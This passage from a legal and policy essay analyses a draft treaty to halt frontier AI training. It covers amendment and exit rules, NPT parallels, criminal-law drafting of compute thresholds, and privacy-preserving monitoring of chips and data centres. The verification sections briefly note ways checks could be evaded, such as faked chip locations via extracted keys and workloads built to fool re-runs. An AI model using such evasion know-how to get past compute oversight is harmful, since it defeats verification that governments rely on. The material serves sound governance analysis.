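|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent Security Council members | Very little; the change binds it |
| NPT | A majority of parties, including the recognised nuclear powers and all parties on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Refuse to ratify and keep the old rules |
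| Montreal Protocol, for faster cuts | Two-thirds of parties, with majorities of both developing and richer countries | Leave on a year's notice |
| MIRI draft | The Executive Council alone | Leave on a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters |

A state can validly consent to future amendments in advance, since the Vienna Convention lets each treaty set its own amendment procedure. But here it would be agreeing to whatever two other governments later decide. Scher and colleagues reasonably want rules that can keep up with AI. The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty's limits can be tightened without every party ratifying again. An AI agreement could use the Protocol's double majority and keep the founders' vetoes.

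Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it has no UN seat and China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan under a three-way agreement with the United States. They write that Taiwan never signed the NPT, but the government in Taipei ratified it in 1970, the year before it lost China's UN seat to Beijing. The precedent is weaker than it looks because Taiwan had already accepted the nuclear rules when its status changed. Under an AI regime, Taiwan would have to accept new rules from a body in which Beijing holds a veto and which could cap annual AI chip production. Taipei would at least need the right to approve inspectors, and it would probably refuse any who worked for Beijing.

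### What the nuclear treaty predicts

The NPT, in force since 1970, is the longest-running test of an unequal bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a bomb before 1967, and forbids other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

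About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers. But the five original nuclear powers still have their weapons, even though the International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that states must bring disarmament talks to a conclusion. By Finke's count, 95 states have signed a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

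India never joined the NPT. In the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests that year by asking why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. Ten years later, the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow nuclear trade with India even though it had not joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for such trade could reasonably feel cheated.

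The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one important way, because its cap on new training would also bind the United States and China, which would have the most to give up. But existing models could keep running, and Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of them had already passed the size above which training would be banned outright. A newcomer could not train an equivalent. The draft's starting date would work rather like the NPT's 1967 cut-off, although anyone can download many of these models.

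The draft also makes peaceful use subject to permission. The Technical Body may exempt medical technology or self-driving cars from the training limits, but either founder can veto the exemption. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the Council's consensus. Nuclear diplomats have argued for decades about whether Article IV covers uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel or bombs, and chip factories would lead to the same argument.

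The nuclear record suggests that nearly every country might eventually join an AI agreement, then spend decades arguing over access and the founders' promises while a few holdouts stayed outside it. That counts as a fairly good result for nuclear weapons, but it would be a failure by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

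### Leaving the agreement

An NPT member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice just before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

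The MIRI draft is meant to prevent a repeat. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and it could still face protective action afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The rule would also be hard to apply equally. The coalition could perhaps collect a small country's chips, but nobody could make the United States or China surrender theirs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, so that leaving would at least have consequences for the founders too.

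Harsh exit terms can defeat their purpose, because a government may refuse to join an agreement it cannot leave. Finke adds that a party left with too little sovereignty becomes more likely to cheat. The coalition could soften the terms by paying for surrendered hardware and letting the departing country's hospitals and businesses rent monitored chips elsewhere.

### Who pays and who benefits

A halt would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal of money. Poorer countries would lose the chance that better AI would speed up growth or find treatments for diseases that drug companies neglect. Nobody knows how large that loss would be, but it would be smaller than the loss of AI altogether, because existing models would remain available and specialised medical AI might get exemptions.

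These countries did little to create the danger, since American and Chinese companies lead frontier development. Climate treaties address a similar imbalance with "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has duties but richer ones do more. The United States and China are also much better able to pay, so charging them for the regime makes sense even to someone who rejects the argument from blame, as an AI company might on the grounds that it has not yet harmed anyone in the way a coal plant has.

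Many governments in Africa, Latin America and South Asia have emphasised access to AI and a say in its rules. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) treats AI largely as a tool for development. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, South Africa and China, called for a central UN role in AI governance and stressed digital sovereignty and the right to development. China would find it awkward to reconcile that position with a two-member Executive Council.

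Some scholars from these regions put more weight on the danger. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI should concern governments far from where companies build it. An unrestrained race could be worse for Malawi than for California, because Malawi would face the same risk of extinction, receive almost none of the profits, and have less money to defend itself against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues add that a race could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people, few of whom are likely to be accountable to voters in Malawi. This gives poorer countries a strong reason to want a halt, but it doesn't explain why two governments should run it.

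Shared access to safe AI could make up for part of the loss if the promise were binding. COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because rich countries had bought up the early supply. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by reserving a fixed share of monitored computing capacity for poorer parties and letting them choose how to use it within the cap.

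### Reassuring other states

Access to chips would not reassure a government that fears for its country's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. The paper mainly aims to prevent a war in which a frightened rival attacks first.

They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. These steps are easy to take, so they are limited evidence of a government's intentions. A government that intended to dominate others could take them, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. Even a sincere government might change its aims once it had that power, or lose an election to someone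 with different aims.

Their more ambitious idea is for the United States to place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. It could put many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. Patell and Guest doubt that Washington would accept this today, and they are not sure it should.

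Their proposal is about powerful adversaries, but a country such as Kenya or Malaysia cannot frighten the United States into making concessions. A treaty could adapt the idea by requiring both founders to keep some of their chips in smaller member states, which would give those states leverage they lack on the Executive Council. As Patell and Guest warn, an aggressive power might try to take its chips back by force, so the host would need to be able to destroy them quickly.

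## Writing a prohibition people can obey

A state that joins an AI agreement has to turn its promises into rules for its own residents, and it may punish people only for breaking rules they could have known about. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when they did it. A court may not impose a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time, and if a later law lightens the penalty, the offender benefits. The Human Rights Committee reads the article as also requiring criminal laws to be clear and precise.

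American courts reach a similar result through the "void for vagueness" doctrine. Judges strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide for themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court did not object to laws that require judging how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

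Courts expect professionals to do more than other people to find out what a law prohibits. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products reserved for pharmacies. The legal definition of a medicine was unclear, but a person running a shop could have asked a lawyer. The MIRI draft would apply both to OpenAI, which can also ask a lawyer, and to a graduate student with a few chips, who probably can't.

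### Assuming the worst about a defendant

Under Article II of the draft, AI development that both lacks the Coalition Technical Body's authorisation and violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It is unclear whether the "limits" are only the outright bans or also include the 10^22 FLOP threshold above which a training run needs approval.

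The rule has a sensible purpose. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can test for that before training. Without the rule's assumption, a government caught with a huge secret run could spend months claiming the run was for weather forecasting.

The sentence becomes a problem if a country copies it into its criminal code. A hospital group might train a diagnostic model, miscount its compute, and reach 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP without permission. It would have broken the rules, but the law would treat it as trying to build a machine that could kill everyone, and the draft gives it no way to prove otherwise.

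Article 14 of the covenant gives defendants the right to be presumed innocent until the state proves guilt. The European Court allows some presumptions against a defendant, within reasonable limits, if the defendant can still mount a defense. American law is stricter. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume intent in a way that relieves the prosecution of proving it.

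The simplest repair is to take the aim out of the crime and require knowledge instead. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal challenges that American AI rules would face, describe a stricter model. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who pass on nuclear secrets intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. That test would let nearly everyone off here, since AI developers generally believe they are doing good. A workable clause might read:

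Between Parties, an unauthorised training run above the Strict Threshold is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. The Party concerned may rebut the presumption with code, data and logs. The presumption has no effect in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove that the accused knew the run would exceed the threshold or deliberately avoided finding out.

### Limits that have to fall

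A FLOP limit looks like the clearest rule in the draft because a developer can work out beforehand whether a run will cross it, but the limit will have to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. A 10^24 FLOP run takes two years on 16 unmonitored H100s. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same hardware could train one in less than a month within three years.

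| Years from the start | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | About 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, the figure drops below 10^22. Anyone with 16 chips could then build a system as capable as the ones the agreement originally banned, in about a week and without telling anybody.

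The threefold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. After three years, 16 chips would need about five days at the fastest rate in that range and four months at the slowest. AI tools that help with AI research could have raised the rate since then, while the agreement's research ban should lower it. A drafter should therefore plan for regular revisions rather than assume one rate.

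Each revision would criminalize something that was legal the day before. To keep pace with a rate of threefold a year, after three years the ban would have to start at 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the duty to report at 3.7 × 10^20. Sixteen H100s would reach the reporting threshold in six and a half hours, and a single H100, which cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, would reach it in a little over four days. Scher and colleagues set the original reporting threshold at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and the lower threshold would remove most of that protection.

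A published timetable would solve much of the notice problem, since developers could see each cut coming:

> The Technical Body publishes each reduction at least twelve months before it takes effect. A developer who lawfully began a run before that date has 60 days to finish it, pause it or obtain permission, and commits no offence by doing so.

The clause would still need a rule for counting compute across training runs. Someone could train an existing model further in three runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, each below the draft's 10^23 limit, and plausibly argue that none of them broke it. If the drafters want successive runs to be added together, they have to write that into the law.

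### Changing the rules overnight

Progress can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days. That is a good reason for the Director-General to have the power to change the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for thirty days, when waiting "poses a security risk".

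As the draft is written, however, an emergency change could be impossible to obey. Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. A small company that owned 12 H100 chips when this happened would immediately have an illegal cluster outside a monitored facility. If national law copied the draft, the company could not split the chips into two groups, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rules. Moving them to a monitored facility would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, unless the move counted as an emergency transfer. Switching them off would not help, because the rule covers where the chips are as well as what they do. States have 120 days to move their clusters when the agreement first takes effect, but the emergency power has no grace period.

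American drug law handles a similar problem better. Chemists can modify a banned drug faster than Congress can ban the new version, so Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must first publish a notice and wait thirty days. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

Thirty days might be too long for a training run. A drafter can shorten the wait by separating the duty to stop from the crime. Inspectors could serve a stop order on a known site immediately, and carrying on after receiving it would be an offence. Everyone else would get a few days:

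An emergency change binds a person when they receive a written order, or 72 hours after publication if they have not received one by then. A person who switches off the affected chips and reports them within that time has 120 days to move them. The Director-General needs the Executive Council's approval to renew the change or issue a similar one.

Without the last sentence, the draft would let the Director-General issue a slightly different change on day 31. The law should also settle whether someone can still be punished for breaking an emergency limit that later lapsed, since that person could claim the benefit of the more lenient law under Article 15. Germany's criminal code resolves this by keeping temporary laws enforceable after they expire for acts committed while they were in force.

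### Research that "materially" advances superintelligence

The research ban is the hardest part to write clearly. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its examples include training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce the computation it needs. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

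A researcher who finds a way to train tumour-detection models on half the usual data may not know whether it also works on chatbots until somebody tries it. Words like "materially" do not make a law too vague on their own, since courts apply such words to real events all the time. But a judge here would have to measure progress towards a machine that nobody has built or knows how to build. That looks a lot like the guesswork that made the clause in *Johnson* void for vagueness. Banning research also raises free speech objections.

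Scher and colleagues word the ban loosely because a ban on today's methods alone would encourage people to invent others. A precise public list of promising but forbidden ideas would also show anyone who wanted to cheat what to study, and a government can't solve this by keeping the list secret and then prosecuting people for violating it.

One option is to publish broad categories of banned work, with numerical thresholds where possible, and settle doubtful cases privately. For instance, the law could define a "dramatic" saving as one that cuts the computation needed to reach a set score on a published test by more than one third. The draft already has a Research Controls division that would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, but it doesn't set a deadline for the answers or commit the division to stand by them.

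In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court counted the chance to ask officials for clarification as a reason to tolerate imprecise business rules. It added that requiring a guilty state of mind can reduce the problem of notice. A redraft could use both:

> The division answers a written question within 30 days. Nobody commits an offence by relying in good faith on its answer, even if the division later changes that answer. If the division misses the deadline, the researcher who asked may proceed until it replies. It is an offence to carry out research knowing that it falls within a published category. A researcher who makes a restricted discovery by accident and reports it within 14 days commits no offence.

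Letting research proceed when an answer is late is somewhat dangerous. The division could reduce the danger by sending a holding order in the most worrying cases, as long as the order had to expire.

### From treaty to statute

Copying a treaty into criminal law can go wrong, as it did in the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical very broadly, which makes sense for stopping governments from inventing new nerve gases. In 1998, Congress put almost the same definition into a criminal statute. Federal prosecutors then used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond went to the woman's house at least 24 times, and the woman's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb.

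In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. The majority worried that the government's reading of the statute would make a federal criminal of a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar. It required a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to cover purely local crimes, and found none. Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, and complained that the majority had made a broad law "broad and unintelligible" by limiting it to chemicals that an ordinary person would associate with warfare. Three justices would have held that the treaty power did not allow the federal government to punish Bond at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

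An AI statute could easily repeat the mistake. The MIRI draft defines AI as a system that performs tasks "requiring cognition, planning, learning" or taking action, and Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad, since it could include spellcheck. Congress should write its own definitions, state whom the statute covers, and rely openly on its power over interstate commerce as well as on the treaty. The government gave up the commerce argument in the lower court in Bond's case, but the argument would be strong for AI because the industry buys chips and sells services across the country.

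Congress would also have to decide how much to leave to an agency. Mark and Scher explain that courts now demand clear authorisation before an agency settles questions of great economic or political importance, and they think no existing agency has the power to license AI models or classify AI research. An international official cannot make these rules for the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as American law, partly because that would raise doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. An American agency would therefore have to adopt each new threshold itself.

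Rulemaking could be slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would roughly halve in those seven or eight months. Agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", but courts interpret this narrowly, and a judge blocked the federal mask mandate for transport during the Covid-19 pandemic partly because the agency had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. Exempting them from White House review seems reasonable, but dropping public comment would be a mistake, because researchers who have to follow a rule are good at spotting unclear wording. A two-week comment period would be a decent compromise outside emergencies.

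Some countries leave agencies even less room to define crimes. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules were crimes. The German parliament would probably have to define an AI offence itself and leave only technical details to regulators.

### Proportionate sentences

Article IX of the draft calls for penalties that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter. In their notes, Scher and colleagues add that the penalties may need to be severe, citing prison terms for leaking nuclear secrets and the harsher punishments for treason.

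A sensible scale of penalties would start with fines for late or careless reports and reserve prison for people who knowingly exceed a limit or disobey a stop order, with longer terms for those who also hide the run from inspectors. Companies need a different scale, because a fixed fine may be trivial beside the value of a better model. The EU's AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Very long prison sentences could backfire, because an engineer who finds that a run has accidentally exceeded a limit would be much less likely to report it if the likely result were twenty years in prison.

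Scher and colleagues go furthest in a footnote, where they suggest that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". This would put such research in the same category as extermination and enslavement. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity must be part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". Training a model, even recklessly, is not an attack in that sense, and the statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. States would have to amend the statute to cover it, and neither the United States nor China is a party.

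They also could not use the new crime against people who built frontier AI before the crime existed. Article 15 allows trials for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by nations. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* traces this exception to concerns that people might otherwise question the war crimes trials after the Second World War. Training a large model is not currently criminal under any such principle.

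The proposal is poor even if it applies only to future conduct. If prosecutors had to prove that a researcher meant to sacrifice humanity, they would hardly ever win, because the people trying to build superintelligence mostly expect it to help. If prosecutors could instead rely on the draft's assumption about aims, engineers at the hospital group that miscounted its FLOP could be tried for a crime against humanity. An ordinary offence of knowingly exceeding a published limit would be one a jury could understand, and it would catch far more of the people the agreement is meant to stop.

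## Monitoring chips and data centres without mass surveillance

Enforcing a ban on large training runs requires some way of finding them. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so regulators can learn a lot by monitoring machines instead of people. Monitoring becomes mass surveillance when it extends to what ordinary users type, or when the size limit is low enough to cover home computers.

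### What a monitor could collect

The table below starts with the least intrusive data.

| Data | What it reveals about people | What it adds to detection | Main privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Buyers' names, mostly companies | Who might own an undeclared cluster | Weak protection in the US; European data protection law covers named people |
| Chip location | Very little in a data centre; a private owner's home address | Smuggling and secret transfers | Same as for sales records |
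| Power use and network traffic | Very little in a data centre; daily routines in a home | Whether chips are busy, and perhaps whether they are training | Strong protection for homes |
| Cloud customers' identities | Who rents computing power, and how much | Links between small rentals by one buyer | Data protection law; limits on police access |
| Declared workloads | Business plans, some staff names | Whether legal work accounts for all the chip time | Mostly trade secret law |
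| Training code and data | Any private messages or medical records in the data | Forbidden methods and false declarations | Data protection law, with extra rules for health data |
| User prompts | Illnesses, politics, legal troubles | Forbidden research done with existing AI | Article 17 of the civil and political covenant; probably a warrant in the US |

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies mostly on the upper rows. Governments would search several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. They would give the Coalition Technical Body a register of their large clusters, with locations and any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Each government would supervise and log the Technical Body's access to training code and data, and inspectors could not take any data away.

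Electricity records show why a monitor shouldn't collect everything it can. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as useful only for clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Sixteen H100s draw roughly 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Searching household meter records would therefore invade many people's privacy and find almost nothing.

American courts would probably object too. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police searched a home when they scanned it from the street for heat from marijuana grow lamps. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a city searched people's homes by using smart meters to record their power use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the meters because the city was running a power grid rather than looking for criminals, a reason that would not apply to an AI monitor.

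The draft doesn't require disclosure of users' prompts, but a later version might. A ban on training does not stop people from using existing models, and a capable enough model could carry out forbidden AI research itself. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously have that ability, but this is less reassuring now that models have improved a great deal. Scher and colleagues also warn that controlling how people use models would take more invasive measures than controlling training. So someone who cares about privacy and expects an eventual cap has a reason to want it early.

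### What privacy law requires

Article 17 of the covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 1988 that an interference can be arbitrary even if a law permits it. The law must also specify when officials may interfere, and a designated authority must decide each case. The MIRI draft lists cameras, power measurements and other methods but says that verification is "not limited to" them. A country that copied this wording into national law would probably fall short of Article 17.

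The European Court of Human Rights has set more detailed rules for mass collection. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned a British programme that intercepted communications in bulk and then searched them. The Court did not forbid bulk interception, but it required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must assess whether each stage is necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards.

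Britain lost because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the types of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. The Court also doubted that collecting records of who contacts whom is any less intrusive than collecting the messages. A monitor that stored cloud customers' traffic records in bulk would need the same safeguards even if it never read a message.

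On the same day, the Court ruled against Sweden, partly because Swedish law didn't require officials to consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which obliges the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A European party could reduce the problem by sending the Technical Body test results and chip counts without names.

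In the United States, the main question is whether people keep any privacy in records that a business holds about them. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court decided that they generally don't. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The government had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations without a warrant, and the Court held that such records reveal too much about a person's life to fall under the earlier rule. A chip invoice looks much more like a bank record, while months of someone's conversations with a chatbot are closer to the phone locations. They are closer still to stored email, for which a federal appeals court required a warrant in 2010.

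Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Signing a treaty does not remove these limits. In 2017 the EU's top court blocked a draft agreement on sending air passengers' data to Canada, partly because Canada could have kept data on travellers who had gone home and posed no apparent risk.

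China's 2021 privacy law forbids companies from giving personal data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. The rule lets the government control what leaves the country but does little to protect Chinese users from the government itself.

### Putting the duties on companies

Chip makers, data centres and cloud providers hold nearly all the records a monitor needs, so the law can leave most individuals alone. The draft does this reasonably well, because people below the 16-chip limit do not have to register their chips. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people assembling larger clusters, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered requiring every such chip to be registered but decided against it.

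Renting chips is harder to monitor than owning them, because a customer can use a large cluster without buying any. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. Banks already have similar duties under a law the Supreme Court upheld in 1974, which requires them to keep customer records and report large cash transactions.

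A sensible identity check would start well above ordinary use. One H100 at full speed takes about 2,800 hours to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so a customer could reach it by renting four chips for a month. If checks began at 1,000 H100-hours a month, anyone renting a single chip around the clock would stay below the limit. A customer could still avoid the checks by splitting a 10^22 run between a few providers, but hiding a 10^24 run this way within a month would take about 280 accounts, and training across so many providers would be slow and difficult.

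Cloud providers can keep the names of customers who pass these checks and release one when an official has a specific reason to suspect a violation, so governments don't need a central list. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. Cloud providers should get that chance, and customers should be told about a disclosure once telling them would no longer harm the investigation.

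### Checking the work without reading it

Commercial secrecy can block an inspection system before anyone raises personal privacy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspection process, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected under it until defectors exposed it. AI companies will be just as protective of their models, so engineers have looked for ways to check a data centre's work without revealing it.

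Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe designs that involve re-running some of the work. A simple version could go like this:

1. The data centre logs every job and sends the monitor a digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the jobs, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the log.
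2. The monitor chooses some of the jobs at random.
3. The data centre loads the code and data for those jobs into a small, sealed cluster that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection.
4. The cluster re-runs the jobs and checks that the results match the log and that the work was legal.
5. The cluster reports "pass" or "fail" and erases the data.

A monitor can detect a hidden run with fairly few samples. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s hides a 10^24 FLOP run among its legal jobs. At full speed the run takes 28 hours, or 3.9% of a 30-day month. If the monitor divides the month's computing into equal pieces and checks n of them at random, the chance of missing the run entirely is (1 − 0.039)^n. If the monitor picks 75 pieces, that chance is about 5%.

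This calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false declaration, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem. The monitor also has to know that the log is complete. Power meters and network taps could show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing or leave enough chip-hours unexplained for a secret run.

Sealing protects ordinary users as well as companies. If the sampled job is a chatbot answering questions, re-running it means processing people's prompts, and sealing the cluster prevents officials from reading them. But even a yes-or-no answer from the cluster can invade someone's privacy if the question is, for example, "Did this person ask about abortion?" The law should therefore limit the cluster to answering a fixed list of questions.

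Some monitoring methods don't require access to files. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the data links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an external link that is fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to usefully join a large training run. To check this limit, the monitor would need to inspect the cables but not the code.

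| Method | What the monitor learns | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site chip counts and cameras | Number and location of chips | Available now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the limit is in place | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Whether the chip's activity matches its declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
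| Re-running work in a sealed cluster | Pass or fail for sampled jobs | Needs trusted clusters and further research |
| Controls built into new chips | Logs or pass-or-fail results | Two to five years |

The last estimate comes from a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues, who knew of no significant progress since then as of late 2025. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an early regime would be more intrusive than a later one.

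A government that has already installed inspectors and cameras has little reason to pay for less intrusive methods. The law could require it to fund them and to switch within a year once independent testers find that they work. The proportionality test also supports switching, because a measure can fail the test if a less intrusive one would work as well.

### Chip location and the American bill

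Verifying chips' location is the part of this system closest to becoming law, and smuggling has created the demand for it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

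On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give businesses new duties to track their chips. These duties are not yet law, but the House could vote on the bill that week.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), an earlier version of the tracking rules, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI data centre chips. This could be an on-site audit, a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location signal from the chip. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

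A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. This is precise enough to catch most smuggling, and it helps protect privacy because the server doesn't learn which building the chip is in. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is that someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location.

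The chip industry has resisted the tracking rules, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

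Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make computers that use the chips vulnerable to attack. On the supporters' side, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the protection in Huizenga's version, which says only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch. The department could still require one under its other powers. If Congress wants a ban, the bill should say that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch.

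Huizenga's version exempts all chips inside the United States. The department could therefore record who uses a chip at a university in Nairobi but not at one in Boston. The department would have to propose how the rules apply in countries with their own privacy laws, but the amendment sets no date for deleting the records.

The MIRI draft goes beyond location tracking by allowing devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any monitoring tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. It would be safer to keep monitoring and shutdown systems separate, so that a hacker or an official who gained access to the monitoring system could not also shut down a hospital's computers.

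### Would it serve authoritarian control?

A government could use a monitoring system to control its population, and could keep the system long after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues raise the first worry and answer that an unrestrained AI race would concentrate power far more. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. That is a poor defence, because a government that already has a large surveillance apparatus can do more with new data.

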